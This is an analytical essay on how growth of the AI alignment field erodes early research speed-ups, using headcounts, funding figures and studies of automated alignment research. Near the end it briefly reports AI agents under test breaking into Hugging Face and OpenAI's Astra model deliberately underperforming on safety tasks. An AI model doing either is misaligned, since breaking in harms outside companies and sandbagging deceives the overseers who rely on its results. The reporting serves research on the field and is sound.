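# How growth of the AI alignment field erodes early research speed-ups

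## What it means for an early speed-up to wash out

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, and to keep that true as the systems become more capable. For years only a handful of people worked on it. Companies, universities and governments now fund much more of it, and the field is still growing. That growth makes it harder to estimate what early work was worth. An early speed-up washes out if it makes little difference by the time powerful AI arrives. This can happen even to a result that put a small field well ahead, because a larger field can do the same work much faster.

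### A month's lead, five years on

This example uses illustrative numbers, not published estimates. A field of 120 full-time researchers does 120 *researcher-years* (one person's full-time research for one year) of work a year, or 10 a month. By luck, a small team produces a result that would otherwise have taken the whole field a month. Powerful AI arrives five years later, when the field has ten times as many people.

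The *speed-up*, or lead, is the time by which a contribution puts the field ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Here it is one month. The *deadline* is the date after which alignment research can no longer affect whether advanced AI goes well. It doesn't have to be the date when any particular system launches. The *effort rate* is the number of researcher-years, or their equivalent in AI labour, that the field puts in per year. It rises from 120 to 1,200 over the five years.

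The *research stock* is all the useful alignment work accumulated up to a given date. If the field had been growing at the same pace before the result appeared, doubling about every eighteen months, its stock on that day was about 260 researcher-years. By the deadline, the stock is about 2,600. The result contributed the equivalent of 10 researcher-years. Its *share at the deadline*, which is that contribution divided by the stock at the deadline, is about 0.4 per cent, down from nearly 4 per cent when the result appeared.

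The *surviving lead* is the part of an early speed-up, in days, that remains at the deadline. A field of 1,200 people does 100 researcher-years of work a month, so it can do 10 in three days. Without the result, the field would have been three days further behind at the deadline, so the surviving lead is three days of the original 30.

### Researcher-years keep their size, months do not

The arithmetic doesn't show that early research is a poor use of time or that it would be more sensible to wait.

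Suppose a researcher can spend one year on alignment, either now or just before the deadline. Assume that she would do the work equally well at either time and that others could equally have done it. Either way, she adds one researcher-year to the total work done by the deadline. Working now looks far more impressive at first because it puts the field about three days ahead, but that lead shrinks to roughly seven hours by the deadline, the same lead she would create by working at the end.

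An early researcher gets the easy problems, but somebody else would have solved those next, and that person now moves on to harder ones. Starting early gets her the credit for the easy results, but her year of work shortens the list of unsolved problems at the deadline by one researcher-year whether she does it early or late.

A month of the whole field's time, however, contains more researcher-years as the field grows. It contained 10 when the result appeared and contains 100 at the deadline. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez rely on this difference in a post on the forum LessWrong, where they urge many alignment researchers to switch to "buying time", meaning work that delays the arrival of dangerous AI. They think a delay is most valuable at the very end, partly because the number of alignment researchers grows every year. On the figures above, they are right about the timing, because a month's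 delay at the deadline would give the field ten times as much research as the early result did. They allow that bringing about such a delay may prove intractable, though they doubt it.

A claim such as "This put us a month ahead" therefore depends on the size of the field at the time. Carrying that month forward unchanged to the deadline in effect multiplies the contribution by ten. But it would also be a mistake to call the work wasted because the month shrinks to three days, since all 10 researcher-years are still in the stock.

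### Where the growth comes from

All of this assumes that the field would have grown tenfold with or without the early result, for instance because AI became more capable and more people took notice. Such growth in effort is *independent growth*. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) describes an example. If advanced AI arrives later, governments, philanthropists and other institutions have longer to become aware that AI might take control from humans and to raise their spending on preventing it. On Forethought's account, they would do much of this without any involvement from the people who work on the problem today.

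*Induced growth* is growth in effort that earlier work in the field caused, through recruits, credibility, tools or research agendas. For example, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, recalls in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that when he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field Dafoe was then trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their advice. If Dafoe's early efforts brought those people in, some of their researcher-years should be credited to him as well as to them. But governments might have sought such experts anyway once AI became important enough, and we cannot tell from a recollection of who came first whether they would have.

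Whether growth is induced makes a large difference. If all growth is induced, every addition to the stock attracts further work in proportion. The earlier result that added 10 researcher-years to a stock of 260 made it nearly 4 per cent bigger, and the stock would then stay bigger by that percentage. At the deadline, that comes to about 100 researcher-years, or a month's work for a field of 1,200 people, so none of the lead has washed out.

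| Illustrative figures | When the result appears | At the deadline, if all growth is independent | At the deadline, if all growth is induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years due to the result | 10 | 10 | about 100 |
| Share of the research stock | nearly 4% | about 0.4% | nearly 4% |
| Lead | 30 days | 3 days | 30 days |

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built a model of each extreme and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them.

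Compounding can preserve a month's lead in alignment research, but it cannot enlarge that lead unless the growth rate itself rises as the field gets bigger. The same question has come up about progress in AI itself. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post warning alignment researchers against advancing AI capabilities, has a graph in which a slight early lift to an exponential curve brings the dangerous threshold much closer. Commenters objected that the lift was not slight, since it amounted to a third or a half of all the time remaining. They pointed out that on an exponential, an advance brings every later milestone forward only by the time the rest of the field would have taken to make the same advance. The objection is correct, and it also applies to alignment research. One commenter allowed for a rising growth rate, under what he called a hyperbolic model.

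Without such an acceleration, the field in the example keeps a lead of between three and thirty days, depending almost entirely on how much of its growth the early work caused.

### Ord's essay on the timing of labour

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when it is done. This became the standard way to frame the general question of when to do such work. Existential risks are dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and Ord counted AI among them.

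Ord's case for waiting is based on what he calls *nearsightedness*. He imagines someone who decides that AI is the largest existential risk and spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. It may turn out that AI was not the most critical risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation would have been the better thing to work on. Ord says nobody could blame her for failing to foresee any of this, but she relied on luck when she could have waited until she knew more. Because of nearsightedness, an hour of work is worth more the later it comes, other things being equal.

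Other things are not equal, and Ord lists four effects that favour earlier work. *Course setting* means noticing that an effort is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it, which is more valuable the sooner it happens. His example is a movement that has trained specialists to fight one particular risk when it should have developed people with more general skills. *Self-improvement* means any lasting gain in capacity that needs little upkeep. For example, a student benefits more from taking a degree at the start of a career than near the end, and an organisation benefits more from reducing its risk of collapse early.

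*Growth*, in Ord's sense, means using labour now to get more labour later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting people who go on to recruit others can do much better. He thinks an hour spent on this early could well yield a hundred hours later, though he gives no data for the figure. He adds that recruitment levels off once the most easily reached people have joined, and that a movement that grows too fast may change its core values or fall apart. His last effect, *serial depth*, is the one he says he is least sure of, and it applies where each stage of the work must wait for the one before, as with the storeys of a skyscraper.

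Ord's rough timetable follows from this: the early years should go mainly to course setting, self-improvement, growth, and building up resources, such as money and political influence, that can be applied to whatever the final problem turns out to be. Most object-level research, meaning direct work on the specific risk, should come later, but early enough to leave time for steps that must be done in sequence.

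Ord does not rule out early object-level research. Some of it may be necessary to find out whether a risk is credible at all, or which part of it deserves attention. Some may give the subject enough academic standing to draw in mainstream researchers. And a movement that stays abstract for too long will struggle to raise money or keep its members. But he explicitly justifies such research by its effects on course setting, self-improvement and growth. An early paper matters less for the month it saves than for the people it brings in and the mistakes in direction it prevents. Whether the last decade got that balance right is still an open question. When the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, featured Ord's essay again in January 2026, the post included a poll on whether the community should have put more into its own growth at the expense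 of research.

Ord's essay discusses growth that early labour causes, but says almost nothing about a field that grows for other reasons. Within days of the essay's appearance on the forum, a reader argued that if the amount of safety work is growing, someone who works sooner does a larger fraction of the total. This is mistaken if the deadline is known, because, as explained above, the final stock of work is the same size whenever she does her year. But the argument holds in the reader's own example, where AI arrives in either 10 years or 50. If AI comes early, the field will have accumulated much less work, so each researcher-year makes up more of it. Ord later added a note to the essay that accepts a version of this argument and credits it to Cotton-Barratt. The argument gives a reason to do more object-level work early than the original essay suggested, as a hedge against an early deadline.

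Ord also assumed that the deadline was distant. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading AI researchers, and concluded that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years off. A wait that long makes nearsightedness severe and gives recruitment decades to compound. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord puts his own median at 2038 for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned. The two thresholds differ somewhat, but the expected year has hardly changed, while the time remaining has fallen by about half. His 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he gives about a one-in-five chance that such AI will arrive within five years.

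A five-year deadline like the one in the example weakens both sides of the 2014 argument. Researchers can see the systems they need to make safe more clearly than anyone could in 2014, and a new recruit has far less time to train and recruit others. Ord still thinks people underrate projects that take five years or more to produce results. He also thinks AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this multiplies the value of direct work done today. For work that others could also do, the multiplier applies only if the deadline comes early or the work draws more people into the field.

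## Measuring the growth of researchers and funding

The field in the opening example grew tenfold in five years, or 58 per cent a year. Most counts of actual researchers show slower growth, but they differ enough to change the five-year result considerably. A field growing at 20 per cent a year becomes two and a half times as large in five years, while one growing at 40 per cent becomes more than five times as large.

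### McAleese's two counts

The most detailed recent count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, September 2025), put technical AI safety at about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) and non-technical AI safety, meaning policy, governance and advocacy, at about 500. Two people who each give half their time to the work count as one FTE. AI safety is broader than alignment, so the technical count also includes people who work on, for example, AI security or tests for dangerous capabilities.

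McAleese looked for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. He then visited each organisation's website and estimated its staff. Non-technical organisations often do other work too, so he guessed what fraction of their people worked on safety. His technical list has 70 organisations, and the 67 still active have 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in total. The largest are the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs and the AI company Anthropic with 40.

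His similar count in 2022 was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. Because the two counts are three years apart, the yearly growth factor is the cube root of the ratio of the later count to the earlier one. Technical staff doubled, which is growth of 26 per cent a year. The total rose from 400 to 1,100, or 40 per cent a year.

McAleese published other rates: 21 per cent a year for technical FTEs, 24 per cent for technical organisations, and about 30 per cent for non-technical organisations and staff. He fitted curves to yearly figures from 2010 to 2025 to get these rates. The 30 per cent must be some kind of average, because he fitted a straight line to the non-technical data, and a straight line adds the same number every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling.

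The longer period explains part of the gap between 21 and 26 per cent, since the field grew slowly before 2020. A more serious problem with the curve is that nobody counted the field every year.

### A curve drawn from one year's data

McAleese had only a 2025 staff figure and a founding year for each technical organisation, so he assumed that each had always been its 2025 size. His estimates therefore include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded, and 40 at Anthropic from 2021. He accepts that this makes the early totals too high.

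Adding up his table by starting date reproduces the curve. The yearly totals, which are not in his post, include 50 FTEs in 2010, 154 in 2020, 386 in 2022, 522 in 2023 and 604 in 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all sixteen totals rises by 21 per cent a year, which matches his published rate. But growth was very uneven, at 12 per cent a year up to 2020, 50 per cent a year from 2020 to 2023, and under 8 per cent a year after that.

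One reader noticed that the curve seemed to be levelling off. McAleese answered that it was only September, so the list lacked organisations that would start later in 2025. That is true, but it can't be the whole explanation, because he assumed that no organisation grows after its first year. His curve therefore shows everyone Anthropic has hired for safety since 2021 as arriving in 2021. This makes recent growth look slower than it was, and growth around 2021 and 2022 look faster.

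In his 2022 post, McAleese assumed instead that each organisation has grown linearly to its present size since it was founded. Applied to the 2025 table, this assumption lowers the 2022 total to about 185 and puts growth since then at 48 per cent a year.

| Technical FTEs | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's two counts | about 300 | about 600 | 26% |
| 2025 table, every organisation always at its present size | 386 | 604 | 16% |
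| 2025 table, every organisation growing by equal yearly steps | about 185 | 604 | 48% |

The same list of organisations therefore gives a growth rate of 16 or 48 per cent, depending on a guess about their past. The 300 that McAleese counted in 2022 falls between the two reconstructions. This is a good reason to trust the counts more than the fitted curve, even though there are only two counts.

The 2022 model predicted that technical staff would grow by 28 per cent a year and reach 484 in 2025. McAleese later counted 604, and he puts the error at about 20 per cent. Nearly all of the error comes from the starting point. Reaching 484 in 2025 at that growth rate implies about 230 staff in 2022, well below his own count of 300 for that year. Starting from 300, the same rate gives about 630 in 2025, close to the 604 he counted. This is only modest support for a growth rate between 25 and 30 per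 cent, because the same person made both counts with much the same idea of what to include.

The non-technical counts are much less reliable. Growth from 100 to 500 in three years is 71 per cent a year. But of the 489 FTEs in McAleese's 2025 table, 294 are at organisations that already existed in 2022, when he found only 100 in the whole non-technical field. Either those organisations nearly tripled their safety staff or he used a broader definition of the field the second time. He also cites a rise from 45 to over 300 in the number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar, but people choose those labels themselves, and this one has become fashionable.

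All of this affects the 40 per cent figure for the field as a whole, because four in seven of the people added since 2022 are non-technical. For a lead in alignment research, the technical figure is the relevant one, because a lawyer who joins the European AI Office may do a great deal for safety but doesn't shorten the time the field would need to repeat a technical result.

### Errors of level and errors of rate

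Every count finds only part of the field. If that part stays the same, the count gets the size of the field wrong and its growth right. When the part changes, the growth is wrong as well:

measured growth factor = true growth factor × change in coverage

Suppose the field doubles in three years while the share of it that a researcher finds rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The researcher's count then rises by a factor of 2.4, so the field appears to have grown by 34 per cent a year when it actually grew by 26 per cent.

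A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI wrote that McAleese's post credited the centre with 10 technical FTEs when the number was closer to 18. If McAleese missed a similar proportion in 2022, the error lowers the headcount but doesn't affect the growth rate. The researcher's larger objection was that the post counts people at AI safety organisations, while many academics work on safety full time without calling it that or belonging to such an organisation. McAleese agreed that he was using work at these organisations as a proxy for work on AI safety, and said he might add an "other" category.

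The academics seem to make up a growing share of the field, so they matter more than they would if their share were steady. A language model given the title and abstract of every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, classed 101 as AI safety in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. Some of the rise came from the conferences getting bigger. They accepted 38 per cent more papers in 2025 than in 2024, so the share of safety papers rose by less than their number, from 4.2 to 6.1 per cent. The change in who wrote the safety papers matters more for the head counts. Known safety organisations or funders had a part in 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 and 150 of the 954 in 2026.

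The count starts from only nine papers, and the classifier was broad enough to include many papers that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Some authors may also have relabelled work they were already doing. Even so, if most new safety papers come from people outside the organisations on McAleese's list, his list covers a shrinking share of the field and his growth rate is too low.

China is another gap in McAleese's count. He used mostly English-language sources, and only one group on his technical list is plainly Chinese, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI identified 28 key research groups in July 2026, 20 of them at universities. If the other 27 had just five people each, they would add 135 to the technical total. Concordia also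 found about 36 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. That would be growth of 74 per cent a year, but each figure covers a single month, and researchers tend to release papers in bursts around conference deadlines.

Some readers thought McAleese had counted too many people. His non-technical list gives 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a member of the centre said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant and that other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, probably had the same problem. McAleese offered to lower the figure. The overcount makes growth look slower in his fitted curve, which includes all 25 from the centre's start in 2016, but faster in his comparison of the two counts, because in 2022 he had counted only four or five people there.

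### Inside the AI companies

Readers also thought the counts for the big AI companies were too small. McAleese had included only teams that work full time on safety, judging partly by what they publish, and he acknowledged that his counts might be out of date because these companies have grown so fast. The companies don't publish the numbers. Parmy Olson reported in a March 2026 Bloomberg column, which Mint carried as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, that they had declined to give her any, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles.

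Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them. McAleese's technical list, from six months earlier, has 85 for the first three companies together and no entry for xAI. The difference between the two counts can't be used to measure growth, because Glass.ai included a much wider range of people, such as those who protect the companies' systems or look after users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and outsiders who report security flaws for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still said the numbers were too low, and Anthropic argued that safety work was spread across all its main teams.

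Replacing McAleese's 85 with Glass.ai's 373 raises the technical total by almost half, to about 890, though some of the extra people do work that has no bearing on alignment. We can't use the 373 to estimate growth until Glass.ai repeats its search. The growth of these companies as a whole suggests that their safety teams have grown faster than the independent organisations. If so, their absence from the count is another reason to think 26 per cent is too low.

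### Applicants, fellows and working researchers

Most new researchers enter the field through fellowships, which are short training programmes under a mentor. MATS is one of the best known. Ryan Kidd, who helped to build it, writes in *AI safety undervalues founders* that applications from would-be mentors are growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and applications from would-be fellows by 1.8, but "deployed research talent" by only 1.25. He says that the post has less evidence behind it than he would like and that he has an interest in the matter. He doesn't give the head counts behind the rates or say which years they cover.

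After four years at Kidd's rates, there would be ten times as many applications but only about two and a half times as many researchers. Judging the field's growth by applications would therefore make an early lead look far more fragile than it is. The last of the three rates, 25 per cent a year, is close to McAleese's 26 per cent, but the two sources are not independent, because McAleese thanks Kidd for data on safety organisations.

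Figures for 2026 are harder to reconcile. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects between 2,000 and 2,500 people to finish research fellowships this year. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 fellows went on to work in AI safety. If that held for all fellowships, they would add 1,600 to 2,000 people to a field that McAleese put at 1,100, more than doubling it in a year. No head count shows growth close to that. Zurek doubts that other programmes do as well as MATS, particularly the short or remote ones. Some people also take two fellowships in a row, or were already working in the field before they started. The field may also be much bigger than 1,100.

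Zurek could not find a reliable count for 2026 and lists one among the things she most wants published. She treats Benjamin Todd's 2023 estimate as the latest good one, which suggests she gives little weight to McAleese's.

It is also unclear how to count fellows. If each does research for three months, 2,000 fellows contribute 500 researcher-years, nearly as much as everyone on McAleese's technical list does in a year. But most fellows are beginners, and experienced people have to spend time supervising them. Zurek's sources agree that senior researchers who can supervise are the scarcest people in technical safety. Employers therefore hire only juniors who can already work on their own, which helps explain how applications can nearly double every year while the number of working researchers grows by a quarter.

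Technical FTEs are the best series for estimating how quickly a lead in alignment research erodes, and 26 per cent a year is the best single figure for their growth. That figure is probably too low. A more thorough search in 2025 will have raised it somewhat, but the growth of safety work at universities and large AI companies biases it downward, and the conference papers suggest that the second effect is larger. It makes sense to repeat any calculation at 40 or 50 per cent to see whether the answer changes. All these rates cover only people and leave out research done by AI systems.

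### Why funding is a poor substitute

Growth in funding may be no easier to measure than growth in the number of researchers, even though grants have amounts and dates. Zurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), that 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide work on AI safety and together give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Zurek thinks Coefficient Giving probably accounts for well over half of all philanthropic money in the field. Hazell's estimate gives only a rough total for a single year, and calculating a growth rate requires a comparable figure from another year. Because one funder is so dominant, the total can also rise or fall sharply when that foundation changes its priorities, even if the number of researchers barely changes.

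The other large sums cited in discussions of AI safety funding are of different kinds, so adding them together would give a very high growth rate that means little. Some are only promises. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of its computing power to safety research and set up a "Superalignment" team to lead the work. Within a year the team was gone and both its leaders had left, as the column in Mint reports. Counting the pledge in 2023 would show a surge in safety work in a year when little of the promised effort took place.

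Government money has the same problem. In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives released a draft bill that would give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced AI. That is a large sum for an organisation that McAleese credited with 10 FTEs. But Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that House Democrats intended to strongly oppose the bill and that Republican leaders were also sceptical. The right entry for this money is zero until Congress approves it and the centre spends it.

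Investment in a company differs from a grant for alignment research, even when the company has "safe" in its name. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a report in The Economist that 29 new AI laboratories raised $23 billion within about two years. One of them, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $8 billion, many times what all the alignment grantmakers together give in a year. The company says it wants to make AI more capable while keeping safety ahead. Nobody outside it can say how much of the money pays for alignment research, and its investors expect a return from a product.

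Some money given for the sake of AI safety funds no research, such as donations to political campaign groups. In October 2026, less than three weeks before the US midterm elections, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described the campaign groups that favour AI safety as a major funding force. Their main opponent, which had started with more than $100 million from donors in the technology industry, reported no new donations for the quarter. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) had reported the same shift two days earlier. Winning elections may well be a good use of the money, but it doesn't belong in an estimate of how fast the field could repeat an early research result.

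China has no starting figure for charitable funding of AI safety. According to EconoTimes, the national statistics on charitable giving have a category for scientific research but do not separate out AI safety. The article quotes the writer Nick Corvino, who says independent safety researchers there have "basically no money". The number of Chinese safety papers still increased, because universities and state-backed laboratories pay for most of the work. Research can therefore grow without any visible growth in safety funding.

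Even a clean series of actual spending would not track research closely. Researcher-years depend on three things:

researcher-years = money spent × share that goes on research ÷ cost of one researcher-year

In a hypothetical example, a field's budget doubles from $200 million to $400 million. The share spent on research drops from 80 to 60 per cent as donors turn to policy and campaigning, and the cost of a researcher-year rises from $200,000 to $280,000 because salaries have risen and experiments need more computing power. The doubled budget pays for about 860 researcher-years, up from 800, an increase of only about 7 per cent.

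Giving money away well also takes people. Hazell says that grantmaking teams are so stretched that they pass up promising projects. According to Zurek, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, grew from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient Giving tripled its technical AI safety team over the same period. This growth should get money to projects sooner, but it doesn't directly address the shortage of senior researchers, who take years to train.

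The biggest new source of funding may be the AI companies' own staff and early investors. In spring 2026, when Zurek was writing, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave an 84 per cent chance that Anthropic would list on the stock market by the end of March 2027. She expects a listing to bring in far more money than the field is ready to manage. Some of it could sit in a foundation's account for years while grantmakers look for people to fund. The money counts towards an estimate of the effort rate only from the year it pays for research, however early the donor pledged it.

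## Projecting research effort up to the deadline

McAleese's counts cover the field's growth between 2022 and 2025. To forecast from them, we have to assume that whatever drove that growth will continue until the deadline, and it may not. Recruitment could level off, a frightening accident could bring in thousands of people, or AI systems could take over much of the work.

The calculations that follow are illustrations, not published forecasts. They start from the 604 full-time researchers on McAleese's 2025 list and use his fitted growth rate of 21 per cent a year, which is probably on the low side. They also need a starting stock. If a field has always grown at 21 per cent a year, its stock is its present effort rate divided by the natural logarithm of 1.21:

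604 ÷ ln 1.21 ≈ 3,170 researcher-years

### If recruitment continues or stalls

After five more years of 21 per cent annual growth, the field has about 1,570 researchers and a stock of about 8,200 researcher-years. The final stock depends only weakly on the growth rate. If the rate were 40 per cent in both past and future years, the field would end with about 3,250 researchers, but less work would have accumulated by 2025, so the final stock would be about 9,700 researcher-years.

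Growth stays steady if the field produces supervisors as fast as it recruits beginners and funders keep paying for the positions. The clearest sign would be a yearly head count, made under the same rules each time, that keeps rising at about the same rate. Employers would also keep hiring about the same share of people who finish fellowships.

The field's growth could level off because of the shortage of senior researchers that Zurek describes. AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks on their own, might make the shortage worse. An employer whose agents can write and debug experiments has less reason to hire beginners, and beginners who are never hired don't become supervisors. The first signs would be fellows taking a second or third fellowship because they can't find a job, and applications rising while the number of filled posts stays flat.

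If growth continues for two years and then stops at about 880 people, the final stock is about 7,300, only 11 per cent below the steady path.

### A moment after which most of the effort arrives

A late surge would matter far more. A post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, gives the argument for expecting one. At some future time t′, an event leads the world to put many more resources into alignment. The event might be a terrible AI accident, documented proof that an AI system partly deceived the people overseeing it, or AI producing most of GDP. More than 90 per cent of all alignment resources might then arrive between t′ and either a catastrophe or a decisive act that prevents one.

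On this view, the gap between t′ and the deadline largely determines how much alignment research is done in total. According to the post, government limits on computing power could therefore reduce that total. If chips and software keep improving, the limits may delay t′ without delaying dangerous AI.

In the illustration, the field starts its fifth year with a stock of about 6,790 researcher-years and would normally add 21 per cent to it, or about 1,430. If effort is ten times the normal level throughout that year, the field adds about 14,300 instead, and the final stock is 21,100 rather than 8,200. Even then, the last year holds only 68 per cent of the total. To hold 90 per cent, it would have to produce nine times as much as all the years before it:

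surge needed = 9 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 43 times the normal effort

| Illustrative path over five years | Final stock, researcher-years | Share done in the last year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stops after two years | 7,300 | 12% |
| Steady growth of 21% a year | 8,200 | 17% |
| Steady growth, with tenfold effort in the last year | 21,100 | 68% |
| Steady growth, with 43-fold effort in the last year | about 68,000 | 90% |

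A 43-fold surge means about 61,000 full-time researchers, more than five times the entire staff of the four AI companies that Glass.ai examined. The argument is more plausible if the surge lasts longer, because a 12-fold surge, or about 14,000 people, would be enough over the final three years before the deadline.

The research stock counts only useful work, however, and the post's author expects most AI researchers who try alignment either to have little impact or to reinvent existing work. If only one newcomer in ten does anything useful, the tenfold surge brings the final stock to about 9,500 instead of 21,100. The author would prepare by writing guides to known dead ends, stating sub-problems clearly enough for outsiders to work on them, and building training that could handle 10,000 people. These preparations have to come before the surge, while experienced researchers still have time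 for them.

A commenter doubted that a disaster would bring in the resources, asking whether COVID, a massive and obvious biological disaster, had led to huge amounts of competence and money going into pandemic prevention. The comment contains no figures, but it is a fair challenge to the assumption that t′ will come. The post proposes asking machine-learning researchers which events or capabilities would make them seriously consider switching to alignment. Their answers would be weak evidence, since people predict their own behaviour badly, but a survey could collect them without waiting for an accident.

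In an accident in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company used its computing power afterwards. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for reinforcement-learning experiments with its Astra models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. This surge lasted less than three weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI imposed further restrictions on Astra because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra fell by 59 per cent, and work on other models absorbed about 85 per cent of what Astra had lost. OpenAI doesn't report that the freed capacity went to alignment.

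The accident also led OpenAI to bring in outsiders. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI had signed agreements by November to give four independent evaluators access to unreleased models, training data and source code. All four already worked on such problems, so the agreements do more to improve evaluators' access than to increase their number.

Some deception has been documented too. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) notes that OpenAI caught Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. Milder versions of two of the post's three triggers have therefore already occurred, but no head count yet shows a tenfold influx. A worse accident might still cause one. Signs of an influx would be established machine-learning researchers moving into alignment, and governments and companies actually spending new safety budgets.

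### Research with a score and research without one

AI labour could produce a surge without the need to recruit or train thousands of people. In an early success, Anthropic reported in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (spring 2026) that its agents outperformed human researchers when working on how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried the approach on ten common faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a way to retrain a small open model,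 and write up the method before seeing any results. It would then train the model for about half an hour on one chip and receive a score based on three to five public benchmarks. The agents could see each other's results and build on them. A separate monitor blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model, and any method that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities was disqualified.

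The best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, according to Anthropic. For all ten faults, the best method also improved on the original model in a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Together they covered seven of the ten faults. The agents overtook the best human proposal after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average over six people. The agents' best method performed only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The humans also had a single attempt and no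 results to learn from, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues accept both points and do not treat this as a direct comparison.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours it had closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The trial measured only the ten faults and used the same kind of automated audit whose score the agent had been trying to improve, so it doesn't show that 60 hours of AI work can replace the rest of that training.

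The experiment's main limit is that every task came with a score. Chen and colleagues note that some faults have no benchmark because they are rare or new, and that benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. They also note that nobody tested whether the improvements survive further training. The runs took half an hour, so the agents could try hundreds of ideas, but more serious faults might appear only after an AI system has worked for days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. The study's title on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog includes "reliably", but the paper's title omits that word and adds "well-characterized".

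In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model, Opus 4.8, work with no fixed score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on how far researchers can control the personas that language models adopt. An agent had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with $3,000 for AI usage and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then judged the result.

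The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, all without human help on the engineering. The judges still rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The judges thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own ideas. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests, and never went back to them. AI reviewers spotted many of the faults the human judges later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

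Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Neither paper came close to acceptance, so these objections are less serious than they would be for a near miss. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software, and saw most of the same failures.

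Since both studies used Opus 4.8, the difference in their results probably comes from the tasks. When somebody has already decided what to measure, an agent can try one method after another and keep what works. It does much worse when it has to decide whether a result answers the question or whether to abandon the approach.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, makes a similar distinction. He expects agents to become good at running alignment experiments at about the same time as capabilities research, because both need much the same skills. Conceptual work, such as deciding what an aligned system would be and how to measure it, is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress. He counts designing benchmarks as conceptual work, although it is often the hardest part of an experimental project. If he is right, AI labour will surge first in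 research that people have already made measurable.

### Why an agent is not a researcher-year

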